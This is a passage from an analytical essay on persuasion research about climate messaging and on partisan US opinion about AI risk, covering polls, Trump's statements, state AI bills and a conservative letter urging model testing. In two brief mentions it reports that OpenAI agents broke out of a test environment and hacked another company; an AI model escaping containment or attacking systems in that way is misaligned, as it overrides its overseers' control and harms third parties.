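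Some of the partisan gap on climate change may also come from how people answer survey questions. The 2014 and 2016 surveys by Van Boven and colleagues found that most Republicans believed in climate change, though less strongly than Democrats. In Pew's 2026 survey, by contrast, 21% of Republicans thought warming was mostly due to human activity. These surveys asked different questions in different years, but wording seems to affect the answers. Republicans and Democrats agree more when a survey uses the Environmental Protection Agency's description of climate change than when it uses only the terms "climate change" or "global warming". Some people may treat the bare terms as a test of party loyalty and say what they think someone like them is supposed to say.

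If so, a party leader's endorsement could change what people tell pollsters without changing what they privately think. That would still help a campaign, because people who feel free to say they accept the science may also talk about it with friends or write to their representative. It would help less if the aim were to change how they vote.

Donald Trump, the strongest Republican cue of recent years, questions global warming and opposes efforts to limit it. *Elite cues and public climate attitudes* (2025) uses his presidency to test whether Republicans' views follow those of a leader they agree with. A simple version of the theory would predict that Republicans became more sceptical once he took office. Grist's *Despite Trump, more Republicans grasp that climate change is our fault* reported that they became less sceptical, and suggested that Republican voters return toward the scientific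 consensus when their leaders talk less about the climate. This would fit the theory if how much leaders say matters as well as which side they take. But a theory that can explain either a rise or a fall in scepticism is hard to prove wrong, unless researchers measure how often leaders speak before they look at the polls.

The same pattern appeared more quickly during the Covid-19 pandemic. Many Republican leaders at first dismissed the coronavirus as a hoax or a kind of flu, then changed their minds, and Republican opinion shifted with them, according to Merkley and Stecula. The parties' messages later diverged again, and so did their supporters' views and behaviour. Supporters may well have been following their leaders, but they could also see hospitals filling up, which would have worried many Republicans whatever their leaders said.

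### Keeping an issue away from the parties

Merkley and Stecula advise keeping scientific questions out of party politics where possible. They admit this is difficult, because an issue that requires new laws must involve politicians, who attract the attention that divides the public. Gore's film probably did more than anything else to make Americans notice climate change, and it did so by tying the subject to a man most Republicans disliked. A quieter campaign might have caused less hostility, but it would have reached fewer people.

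When politicians have to be involved, support from both parties looks safer than support from either alone. A study of European Union countries found that the public was more likely to recognise the threat of climate change where political leaders were united on environmental issues. The cause could run the other way, since leaders may find it easier to unite where voters already agree. But the Australian experiment, which doesn't have this problem, found that joint support brought voters closer together.

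Local politics may be the easiest place to find such pairs. Surveys that Merkley and Stecula cite found widespread agreement between Republican and Democratic state and local officials that global warming exists, and on some policies to deal with it. A Republican mayor has less influence than a senator over what voters think the party believes, but she is easier to recruit. If several mayors from both parties spoke together, a Republican listener would have less reason to guess that his party opposed their message.

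## How large and lasting the effects of climate messages are

Climate messages have limited effects, even when the right senator, pastor or general delivers them. *Influencing climate change attitudes in the United States* (Rode, Dent and colleagues, 2021) combined 76 experiments with a total of 76,033 American participants. In each experiment, researchers randomly assigned people to receive either a message about climate change or no such message, then asked about their attitudes.

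Messages meant to increase belief or concern had an average effect of 0.08 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.10. The standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. An effect of this size raises the share of an audience that accepts a claim from 50% to about 53%, or from 20% to just over 22%. Climate Advocacy Lab, a group that shares research with climate campaigners, describes the average as one changed mind for every 43 people who see a message.

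Some attitudes moved more than others.

| Attitude | Average effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Climate change is happening | 0.12 |
| Climate change is a risk | 0.11 |
| Humans are causing it | 0.10 |
| Concern or worry | 0.08 |
| Support for climate policy | 0.01 |

The near-zero effect on policy support fits Zhou's failure to win Republicans over to climate taxes and regulation. Unlike beliefs, policies have costs. But Rode and colleagues point out that some messages may have been designed only to change beliefs, with a policy question added to the survey, so messages designed to win support for a law might do better.

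The average effect was 0.07 among conservatives and 0.09 among both moderates and liberals, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some messages could still persuade conservatives more and others liberals more, since these differences would cancel out in the averages. There were too few experiments of each type to look for such patterns.

The meta-analysis can't be used to rank messengers either, because it sorts messages by theme, not by speaker. The closest theme is religion, which includes endorsements by figures such as the Pope and has an average effect of 0.14 across five samples. National security has an average of 0.06 across three. Both themes have fewer samples than the paper requires for a trustworthy estimate. Climate Advocacy Lab is suitably cautious when it tells campaigners that using conservative leaders "may" be among the better ways to persuade conservatives.

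### The best-known messages, tested together

An average over many experiments can mix effective messages with ineffective ones. Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), in *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, tested only the strategies that researchers cite most. Their study is the Stanford-led "tournament" that Reinhart and Pobis described.

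The team first ran five replications of three highly cited strategies and found limited evidence that the strategies persuade people. The replications averaged about 640 participants each (3,216 in total), so any one of them could easily have missed an effect of 2 or 3 points. The team then tested the ten most-cited strategies on 13,544 people. The journal *Nature Climate Change* had accepted the plan for this larger study in August 2023, before the results existed, which makes it harder for researchers to leave out messages that fail.

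Six of the ten messages changed several attitudes, by 1 to 4 percentage points, but none of the ten increased donations to environmental causes. The effects varied little between the parties. Voelkel and colleagues consider this inconsistent with theories that targeted messages work much better on some groups than on others.

These effects give a sense of scale, although they come from whole messages and don't show what changing only the speaker would do. If the most-cited messages in the field move people by 4 points at most, it would be surprising if a change of speaker alone moved one party 5 points more than the other. That could happen, since a famous politician may convey more information than a paragraph of text, but these results are a reason to plan for small advantages.

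Longer exercises can have more effect. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions to catalyze public, political, and financial climate* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 interventions on 31,324 Americans. Each took about five minutes, and many asked participants to write about their own experiences. A control group watched a video about tying knots.

The researchers measured advocacy on scales expressed here as 0 to 100 points. The public awareness scale, for example, counted whether people signed up for a newsletter, shared a video, and promised to talk about the climate or join a march. The most effective exercise told people that collective action works and would make them happier. It raised public awareness advocacy by 10 points and political advocacy by 6. An appeal to keep America's natural wonders pure and sacred raised financial advocacy by 6.

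Promises count toward the score on such a scale, so a 10-point rise doesn't mean that 10 more people in every 100 took action. When the researchers adjusted for demographic differences and left out people who hadn't finished the survey, the 10-point rise shrank to 7 points and the 6-point rise in political advocacy shrank to 3.

The appeal to purity also increased real donations, by 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 10, whereas no message in the study by Voelkel and colleagues did. The difference may come from the format. People who have just spent several minutes writing about the ruin of national parks are probably more willing to donate than people who have read a short text, especially when the researchers supply the money, as they did in the purity study.

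The exercises had less effect on Republicans. None of the 17 clearly raised their public or political advocacy, though the appeal to purity raised their financial advocacy by 7 points. Each group included only about 360 Republicans, so each estimate has a margin of error of 4 or 5 points, and the study could have missed a small benefit.

### An appeal from both parties

One of the 17 exercises did feature politicians. Van Boven and Sherman, whose work supports the case for joint appeals, helped design it. Goldwert and Vlasceanu describe it in the supplement to the main paper, *A Megastudy of Behavioral Interventions to Catalyze Public, Political, and Financial Climate*. Participants read that members of both parties had passed an infrastructure law with money for clean energy, then watched separate videos of Rob Portman, a Republican senator, and President Joe Biden, in random order. Finally,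 they read that this coalition was urging Americans to join it in calling for climate action.

The table shows how far each party's scores differed from those of its own control group, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Outcome, in points | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Public awareness advocacy | +6 (2 to 10) | −3 (−8 to 2) |
| Political advocacy | +3 (0 to 6) | −2 (−6 to 2) |
| Financial advocacy | +2 (−1 to 6) | −2 (−6 to 3) |
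| Promises to fly less and eat less beef | 0 (−4 to 4) | −5 (−11 to 0) |

On public awareness, the joint appeal did 9 points worse among Republicans than among Democrats (p = 0.004). This is weaker evidence of a partisan response than it looks, because all 17 exercises did worse among Republicans on this measure, by about 5 points on average, and all were compared with the same control group. If the Republicans in that group, who watched the knot video, happened to be unusually keen on advocacy, every exercise would appear to do worse among Republicans. The joint appeal's partisan gap was only about 4 points larger than the average, which could be chance.

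The result is still disappointing for anyone who hopes joint appeals will win over Republicans. Unlike joint support in the Australian experiment, this appeal seems, if anything, to have moved the two sides further apart. Biden may have been the stronger cue, since everyone knew who he was and many Republicans disliked him. Portman also talked about faster permits for infrastructure, which Republicans could support without wanting to join a climate march.

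The experiment can't show whether Biden cancelled Portman's effect, because each man had a different video and everyone saw both. Researchers could test this by giving both men the same script, then showing some people only Portman, some only Biden and some both.

### Replies from opponents, and the passage of time

Most of these experiments presented only one side of the argument, but real campaigns face opponents. In Rode and colleagues' analysis, messages accompanied by a sceptic's view or counterarguments had an average effect of 0.01 standard deviations, compared with 0.08 for messages presented alone. This suggests that opposing arguments cancel most of the benefit, though the difference is not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06) and the comparison is between different experiments.

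Sceptical messages on their own had an average effect of −0.29, more than three times the size of the effect of supportive messages. If half of an audience believed in climate change, an effect of this size would reduce that share to about 39%. Rode and colleagues suggest that the difference may arise because people cling to information that gives them hope. A simpler explanation is that most Americans already believed in global warming, about 73% in polls from around that time, so more people could be made to doubt it than could be newly persuaded.

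This matters for anyone trying to persuade their own group when that group is divided, as evangelicals are. The averages aren't broken down by speaker, so they don't show whether a fellow evangelical's argument stays more persuasive after a reply than a stranger's does.

There is even less evidence on whether the effects fade. Goldwert and colleagues invited their participants back after two weeks and found no significant effects. But only about a quarter returned, leaving a median of 457 people per group. Those who returned were also younger, with an average age of 39 compared with 48 in the original sample.

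Based on earlier research, the team expected between 7% and 53% of an effect to last, so the largest effect, of 10 points, could have shrunk to between 0.7 and 5.3 points. According to Goldwert and Vlasceanu, the follow-up had between a 6% and a 62% chance of detecting an effect that size. Its failure to find any effects is therefore only weak evidence that they had disappeared.

Katharine Hayhoe's lecture may have had a more lasting effect on the Dallas Baptist students, but a full lecture isn't much like a short message.

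A convincing test of whether a message's effects last would be expensive because it would need many participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a remaining difference of 5 percentage points between two groups on a yes-or-no question, researchers would need about 1,570 people in each group at the end. If only a quarter of participants came back, researchers would have to start with about 6,300 in each group.

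### How many people a messenger study needs

Measuring the shared-identity advantage takes even more people, because it is a difference between two differences. The calculation below assumes two speakers, two parties and a yes-or-no question on which opinion is close to evenly split. Each of the four combinations of speaker and party is a cell with *n* people.

1. When about half of the people say yes, the variance of one answer is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The variance of the share who say yes in a cell is therefore 0.25/*n*.
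2. The advantage comes from adding and subtracting four such shares, and the variances of independent shares add up. The total is 4 × 0.25/*n* = 1/*n*, so the standard error is 1/√*n*.
3. A study has 80% power if it would detect a real effect four times out of five. With the usual two-sided 5% test, the true advantage must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors from zero.
4. Setting the advantage equal to 2.80/√*n* and solving for *n* gives *n* = (2.80 / advantage)².

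For a 5-point advantage, this is (2.80 / 0.05)², or about 3,140 people in each cell.

| True advantage | People per cell | People in total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 785 | 3,140 |
| 5 points | 3,140 | 12,560 |
| 3 points | 8,720 | 34,900 |
| 2 points | 19,620 | 78,500 |

A study of Republicans alone can detect a 5-point gain for one speaker over another with 3,140 people in total. Testing whether that gain depends on party requires adding Democrats and makes the study four times as large. This is probably one reason so few studies can measure the gain properly.

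Researchers can use a smaller sample if they ask the same question before and after the message. Much of the variation in people's answers comes from opinions they already held, and the first answer lets researchers adjust for those opinions. If the correlation between the two answers is *r*, the required sample is multiplied by 1 − *r*². A correlation of 0.7 would reduce the 12,560 people to about 6,400, and one of 0.8 would reduce them to about 4,500. This is worth doing, although people who have just stated an opinion may be reluctant to change it a few minutes later.

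The same formula can estimate the smallest advantage that each of the main messenger experiments was likely to detect. The figures below assume that each speaker's listeners were split evenly between the two parties. The real samples included independents, so this assumption makes the experiments look more sensitive than they were.

| Experiment | Listeners per speaker | Smallest advantage detectable with 80% power |
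|---|---|---|
| Benegal and Scruggs | 335 | 22 points |
| Bolsen and colleagues | 370 | 21 points |
| Guisinger and Saunders | 500 | 18 points |
| Motta and colleagues | 680 | 15 points |

Rating scales usually give more precise results than yes-or-no questions, so experiments that used them may have been able to detect smaller differences. But the study by Goldwert and colleagues could still reliably detect only differences between the parties of 8 points or more on its public awareness scale. It had roughly 360 Republicans and 560 Democrats for each exercise, and the standard error of a difference between the parties was about 3 points.

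The messenger experiments were far too small to detect a realistic advantage. Bolsen's and Motta's teams found no clear sign that Republicans respond better to a soldier than Democrats do, but those results ruled out only a very large difference. The clearest advantage in this research, for Republican economists who endorsed cap and trade, was about 29 points among people who took a side. An experiment with 2,000 people can detect an effect of that size, but not an advantage of 3 or 5 points.

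Small studies also tend to exaggerate the effects they find. If the true advantage is 5 points and only estimates of about 13 or more count as significant, every significant estimate will be too large. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Goldwert and colleagues checked their results with a method that pulls extreme estimates toward the average. Anyone planning a campaign around the messenger study with the largest effect has reason to expect a smaller effect than the study reported.

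Combining experiments costs less than running one enormous experiment. Sarkar and Coppock's combined estimate for religious leaders does not rule out a useful advantage, but it is much more precise than an estimate from any single experiment in the table could be.

### From changed minds to public opinion

A message's effect on the electorate depends on how many voters see it and how long the effect lasts. If a tenth of voters see a message and it changes the views of 3% of them, opinion among all voters shifts by 0.3 percentage points, or three voters in every 1,000. If half of that effect fades before an election, 0.15 points remain.

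A shift of 0.3 points could decide a very close vote, but a campaign aimed only at Republicans would change the national total by less. If Republicans were half of all voters and a tenth of them saw the message, the shift would be 0.15 points before any of the effect faded.

The same arithmetic can be used to compare a better messenger with a bigger audience. Suppose an ordinary speaker moves the Republicans who hear him by 3 points and a fellow Republican moves them by 5. If each reaches a tenth of the party, the fellow Republican moves the party average by 0.5 points and the ordinary speaker by 0.3. The ordinary speaker could match that 0.5 by reaching a sixth of the party. When the better messenger is hard to recruit, buying more airtime for someone else may be cheaper. Pastors are attractive messengers partly because they already have an audience, however persuasive they are.

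Most of the experiments that Rode and colleagues combined measured the effect of a single exposure, and Climate Advocacy Lab argues that repetition and personal conversation can do more. Repetition may partly explain the unusually large effects of the 2019 advertising campaign, which showed each person about seven videos. But if each showing costs the same, a campaign that shows each person seven videos reaches a seventh as many people as one that spends the same amount showing a single video. The seven videos would therefore need more than seven times the effect of one to change more minds.

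## How American opinion on AI risk divides by party

Republicans and Democrats had disagreed about climate change for years before campaigners began looking for Republican and evangelical messengers. Their disagreement about AI is much newer, and Republicans have already gone from being more worried than Democrats to being less worried.

### How the parties changed places

Every year since 2021, Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. The latest survey took place in June 2026.

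| More concerned than excited | Republicans | Democrats | Republican lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 45% | 31% | 14 |
| 2022 | 45% | 31% | 14 |
| 2023 | 59% | 46% | 13 |
| 2024 | 55% | 46% | 9 |
| 2025 | 50% | 51% | −1 |
| 2026 | 49% | 56% | −7 |

Concern changed at different times in the two parties, so a single event is unlikely to explain both changes. Republicans' concern fell by 9 points between 2023 and 2025 and then levelled off. The first 4 points of that fall came before Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. Democrats' concern stayed at 46% until 2024, then rose by 5 points in each of the next two years.

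Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans, but did not change significantly among more moderate members of either party. Strong liberals and conservatives tend to follow politics closely, so this pattern is roughly what would happen if people were taking their views from party leaders. It would also happen if liberals had come to distrust AI companies, whatever their leaders thought.

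The share of Republicans who are more excited than concerned about AI barely changed, from 9% in 2023 to 10% in 2026. The share who are equally excited and concerned rose from 31% to 40% over the same period, so Republicans who became less concerned seem mostly to have become ambivalent rather than enthusiastic.

Nearly all of the change in opinion about AI's effect on jobs came from Democrats. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years. In 2026, 68% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats did.

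Two surveys from October 2025, close to the point where Pew's lines crossed, found no party divide. *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) describes the first, in which 48.7% of Democrats and 47.0% of Republicans considered AI very or extremely risky for society. In the second, by Clearer Thinking, a group that studies reasoning, political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern about AI. Both reports call AI a non-partisan or relatively non-partisan issue. That was a fair description at the time, but the surveys were taken as the two parties' views passed each other while moving in opposite directions.

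Trump's friendliness toward the industry is one plausible reason for the change. In the 2026 Harris Poll of company reputations, OpenAI scored 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, up from 1 point higher in 2024. Axios suggests that Trump's embrace of AI may be reassuring Republicans, but also notes that young people lean left and fear for entry-level jobs, which would raise concern among Democrats regardless of Trump. The gap for Anthropic, another large AI company, was only 1 point. Anthropic had angered the Trump administration by refusing to remove safeguards against using its technology for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. This fits the idea that Republicans and Democrats judge AI companies partly by their relationship with Trump, though it is only one company.

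### Fear of extinction

In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The gap opened because liberals became more worried, while conservatives' concern barely changed. The 2023 figures probably come from a question that YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults that April.

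This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to warn conservatives about AI catastrophe. Conservative Republicans have become much less uneasy about AI in general, but conservatives still seem to fear catastrophe. The share who are concerned about it, 44%, is about twice the share of Republicans who accept that humans are the main cause of global warming, although being concerned about a possibility takes less conviction than accepting a scientific claim.

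Politico's poll of 13 to 15 September 2026 measured belief in the danger separately from support for action. The research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults and classed them as right or left by their 2024 vote. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% on each side thought that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. The Blaze, a conservative outlet, told its readers that both sides had the same fear.

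That is true only of the most alarmed. Another 17% of the right and 26% of the left saw a significant risk, and 27% and 29% saw a moderate one. In total, 61% of the right and 72% of the left saw at least a moderate risk, a gap of 11 points.

A second national poll, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, found a wider gap. ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos asked 2,545 adults about AI between 9 and 13 October, and 40% of Democrats, 34% of independents and 24% of Republicans rated human extinction a high risk.

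### Pauses and regulation

In Politico's poll, the left preferred pausing AI development to letting it continue unabated by 58% to 28%, while the right preferred a pause by only 44% to 40%. The next table compares these answers with those from other polls in September and October 2026. The Georgia figures come from the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) of 1,000 likely voters.

| Question and poll | Republicans or right | Democrats or left | Gap |
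|---|---|---|---|
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity (Politico) | 17% | 17% | 0 |
| The risk of this is at least moderate (Politico) | 61% | 72% | 11 |
| Extinction is a high risk (ABC/Post/Ipsos) | 24% | 40% | 16 |
| Pause AI development (Politico) | 44% | 58% | 14 |
| Government does not do enough to regulate AI (ABC/Post/Ipsos) | 54% | 80% | 26 |
| Government should do more to regulate AI (Georgia) | 61% | 82% | 21 |

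The parties were further apart on policy than on belief in both national polls. In the Politico poll, the gap was 14 points on policy and 11 on belief, a difference well within the margin of error. The ABC/Post/Ipsos poll is firmer evidence that the policy gap is larger.

Still, 54% of Republicans say the government isn't doing enough to regulate AI. Fear of extinction can't be the main reason, because only 24% see a high risk of it, so at least 30% of Republicans want more regulation without holding that fear. They may be worried about hacking or unemployment, which majorities in both parties rate as high risks. These Republicans would be easy to recruit for a law on cyberattacks, but they might not support a law whose only purpose is to stop AI from escaping human control.

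Republicans and Democrats may well both support keeping AI under human control when doing so requires no sacrifice. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* describes a September poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, in which about eight in ten adults considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Most Republicans and most Democrats agreed. But about three-quarters of Democrats and only about half of Republicans thought that AI was developing too fast. Hardly anyone would oppose human control as an aim, while saying that AI is developing too fast implies that somebody should slow down.

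### The argument about China

The usual Republican objection to slowing AI development is that China would overtake the United States. House Speaker Mike Johnson made this argument in September when he rejected a moratorium, although he added that the models must also be safe. Many voters on the right seem to agree with him. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, quotes Politico's summary of its poll, according to which Trump's voters in particular wanted to keep a lead over other countries. Republicans in the AP-NORC poll also gave competition with China and economic growth a higher priority than Democrats did.

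The belief that China would build the same systems anyway helps to explain how someone can fear extinction from AI and still oppose a pause. On this view, an American pause would not remove the danger and would leave a rival with the most powerful technology. More warnings about how dangerous AI is would not address that objection.

The argument for staying ahead of China is strongest when the danger comes from what people might do with AI, such as attacking other countries. If the danger is that nobody can control the AI, it matters much less who builds it first. An American lead might still help if the United States used it to make its systems safer before going further, but it would have to slow down at some point. The argument also assumes that the two governments can't agree on limits. Hillary Clinton, the Democratic former secretary of state, rejected that assumption in September when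 she urged the administration to "come up with a plan to enlist the Chinese".

A messenger seeking Republican support for a pause would therefore do well to explain what China would do in the meantime. Polls could test how much China matters to Republicans by asking about a pause by the United States alone and one that China also observes. If Republican support were much higher for the second, competition would be a real obstacle. If it weren't, the argument about China may be mostly a respectable way to express a general dislike of regulation.

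### What party leaders told their voters

In the second week of September, a former Anthropic researcher's warning about extinction spread widely online. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, then called for slower AI development. Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who run OpenAI and SpaceXAI, made similar appeals.

Trump responded on 14 September in a series of posts, which the Los Angeles Times described in *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread*. He called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity a "HOAX" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also alleged a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and claimed that only China was happy about it.

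Trump kept to this position all autumn. On 21 September he compared those who warn of extinction to earlier prophets of doom, according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings* (2026). The next day he told the United Nations that his government rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, as quoted in Slashdot's *Trump Denounces Attempts to Control AI* (2026). In November he told Asian and Pacific leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements", and that he opposed any "robust regulation" of it, according to Hindustan Times' *'AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled'*.

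Trump also wants to rename the technology "Super Intelligence". On 29 September he signed an executive order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). This is an odd choice for someone who wants to reassure people, because those who warn of AI catastrophe have long used nearly the same word for the thing they fear. RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Sparks Backlash from Critics* (2026) reports that some conservatives objected when he announced in November that a regulator would make the new term compulsory. Their concern was free speech, not the pace of AI development.

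Other parts of the administration treated the warnings as the work of outsiders. The Defense Department promised "Americanism, not effective altruism" in a graphic it posted. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and many of its members worry about AI. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, accused the companies of seeking a cartel and protection from lawsuits. An AI executive who warns about AI is a surprising source because the warning seems to go against the executive's own interest, but Sacks was telling conservatives that it serves that interest.

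Not all Republican leaders followed Trump. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was working with Democrats on a bill against catastrophic risks such as biological weapons. Representative Anna Paulina Luna of Florida had joined Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, in a similar effort. Representative Jay Obernolte of California and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed putting government auditors inside AI companies and giving the government a "kill switch" for emergencies.

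Democratic leaders warned about AI a few days before Trump's posts. Barack Obama said at a fundraiser that AI should move to the centre of his party's agenda in Congress and in the 2028 campaign. Clinton said that AI was becoming too dangerous to let partisanship paralyse Washington. If Merkley and Stecula are right that Republicans turned against climate science partly because Democrats championed it, Obama's plan could make the cooperation Clinton wants harder to achieve.

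Polls disagree on which party voters trust more on AI. A September New York Times/Siena poll gave Republicans a small lead (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant advantage for Democrats. In the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, 26% trusted Democrats more, 19% Republicans more, and 49% neither.

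Republicans are also divided over Trump's handling of AI. About six in ten Republicans identify with his MAGA movement, and 80% of them approve. Among other Republicans, 49% approve and 50% disapprove, which makes them the more natural audience for a Republican who disagrees with him.

### Whether Trump's posts changed opinion

Trump's September posts can't have caused the shift in Pew's series, because Pew finished its interviews in June. Other polls also show a divide before September. In March, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans told YouGov they were concerned about some technology ending the human race. Trump's earlier praise for AI may have contributed to the divide.

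The gap between the parties appears to have widened between two polls. In May, 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans told YouGov (2026) that AI was developing too fast. In AP-NORC's September poll, the figure was about the same for Democrats but about 50% for Republicans. This difference may not mean that Trump changed many Republicans' minds.

But pollsters differ in how they find respondents, how they word their questions and what they ask first, and any of these can affect one party more than the other. The figures on extinction show how much answers depend on the question. In September, 44% of conservatives were concerned about it, and in October 24% of Republicans called it a high risk. A person can be concerned about something without considering it a high risk, so these figures don't show a 20-point fall in a month. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns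 are rising quickly* (2026) found that 29% of Republicans and 53% of Democrats called AI's risks very serious a few days after the posts. Without earlier answers to the same question, the poll can't show whether the gap had grown.

Even if Republican opinion changed between May and September, Trump's posts were only one of many possible causes. In July, OpenAI found that a group of its AI agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked another company. The industry's leaders then called for a slowdown, and Obama and Clinton joined them. Some of this should have increased Republicans' concern, but Obama and Clinton's involvement may have provoked a reaction against Democrats.

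Politico's poll could provide a better test because its interviews happened to run from 13 to 15 September. Some people answered before the posts of the 14th, and others answered the same questions afterwards. Researchers with the individual responses could compare how people on the right answered on the first and last days. If about 270 of them took part each day, the comparison would have a margin of error of about 8 points and would detect only a large effect. A small change would also be hard to separate from differences between people who answer surveys on a Sunday and those who answer on a Tuesday.

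The October polls show some limit to Trump's influence. A month after he dismissed the need for guardrails, and after he had repeated the point at the United Nations, 54% of Republicans nationally and 61% in Georgia still wanted more regulation. Support might have been higher without his opposition, but he had not yet made regulation unacceptable to most Republican voters. A Republican politician who supports it can truthfully tell voters that most Republicans agree.

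### How AI bills became partisan in the states

Some state legislatures had begun to divide by party over AI by 2021, when Republican voters were still more worried about it than Democratic voters. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) traces how this happened, using four laws passed between 2019 and 2022 and a survey of legislators. It identifies four things that can turn a new issue into a party dispute: how a bill defines the problem, how strong a remedy it proposes, who campaigns for and against it, and which existing area of policy it falls into.

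A 2019 Idaho law covers software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. The bill's supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased, but some legislators denied that it was. The Republican sponsor then argued for transparency instead, saying that nobody could see how the software weighed each factor. He dropped the requirement to show that it was free from bias, and the bill passed unanimously.

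Illinois showed the opposite pattern. Both parties supported a 2019 law that required employers to tell job applicants when AI would assess their video interviews and to obtain their consent. Two years later, a small group of Republicans voted against an amendment that required some employers to report applicants' race.

In Colorado, a 2021 bill on discrimination by insurers' algorithms passed on a party-line vote. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups testified for it, and ten insurance associations opposed it or asked for major changes. The next year, a bill to restrict facial recognition won more Republican votes. Academics were the largest group of witnesses on that bill, and all six supported the restrictions.

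Jacobson and colleagues call the skill shown in Idaho *subsystem shopping*, which means placing a new issue in the policy area with the most favourable politics. They believe this has become harder because AI is now tied to issues that already divide the parties, lobbyists are better organised, and legislators have moved from disclosure rules to stronger measures.

The four laws can't show which trigger matters most. The Illinois amendment introduced race and a reporting duty at the same time, so their effects can't be separated. The study also leaves out bills that failed, where party conflict may have been worse.

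The survey gives stronger evidence of disagreement between the parties than of agreement. Of 7,355 state legislators invited in December 2021, 129 offices replied. Formal government regulation appealed to 67% of the Democrats and 38% of the Republicans, a clear difference even in a small sample. Nearly two-thirds of all respondents wanted to start regulating AI immediately, with no significant difference between the parties. But with only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, the survey could easily have missed a real difference of 15 points.

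None of these laws dealt with AI catastrophe. If the account is right, the risk of losing control of AI has one political advantage because it is a new problem rather than a new version of an old quarrel about race or insurance. But the usual remedies for it, such as a pause, or auditors and a kill switch, would be far stronger measures than telling job applicants that software is watching them, and strong measures divided the legislators.

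Data centres could also draw AI into environmental politics. In *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*, a 2025 poll by EPIC, an energy policy institute at the University of Chicago, Democrats were 13 points more concerned than Republicans about AI's effect on the environment, a smaller gap than for any other industry in the poll. In Georgia a year later, 79% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans opposed building more data centres. Opposition to local data centres is less partisan, and 58% of Republicans nationally don't want one in their own community. People who warn about extinction could find many allies among those Republicans, but if the alliance became best known for arguments about water and carbon emissions, other Republicans might come to see AI risk as another environmental cause.

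## Conservative, religious and military voices on AI risk

In May 2026, more than 60 of Donald Trump's supporters wrote to him about the dangers of AI, urging him to make the government test and approve the most powerful models before companies release them. The signatories included Steve Bannon, a White House adviser in Trump's first term who now hosts the *War Room* podcast, and Amy Kremer, a Tea Party veteran who helped organise the rally before the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. Four months later, Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax.

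### The Humans First letter

Kremer chairs Humans First, the conservative group that organised the letter. About three dozen church leaders signed it, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems*. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* also names Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, and Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against AI's most extreme risks.

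The signatories compared advanced AI with nuclear systems and aviation. Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026) reports that they feared it could help people design biological weapons, break into critical infrastructure or manipulate financial markets. They also mentioned elections, children, workers and the American "way of life". Some of these fears are about catastrophes, mostly ones that people would cause with AI's help.

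One line of the letter, quoted in The Daily Beast's *MAGA Revolt as 60 Rebels Gang Up to Confront Trump*, comes closer to the danger of losing control. It warns that companies might use dangerous systems themselves. Requiring government approval before release would do little to prevent this, because a company can run a model internally for months before releasing it. For example, the OpenAI agents that hacked another company in July were taking part in a test.

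The signatories were careful to sound loyal to Trump. They condemned "unelected elites" and presented mandatory testing as the kind of strong leadership he had already shown. His supporters could agree with them without opposing him, at least until Trump rejected guardrails in September.

The letter had no obvious success. On 21 May, within days of its publication, Trump backed off an executive order on AI, which The Standard's *As Trump cheerleads for AI some in MAGA world fret* calls a last-minute turnabout. Fortune (2026) reported that tech billionaires had convinced him. Daniel Schiff, a co-author of the study of state AI laws, doubted that the letter alone would change policy, but thought the coalition might achieve more over time because it had money, worked in the states and could talk to church groups.

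Supporters of testing could also cite polls. The Future of Life Institute found that 79% of Republican voters wanted the government to test AI models before release. *How President Trump Can Ensure AI Serves Families and Communities* (Cochrane, 2026) reports an Institute for Family Studies finding that 90% of Trump voters supported mandatory safety testing. But each organisation had a staff member among the signatories, and few people would tell a pollster they oppose safety tests.

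### Geoffrey Miller's case to national conservatives

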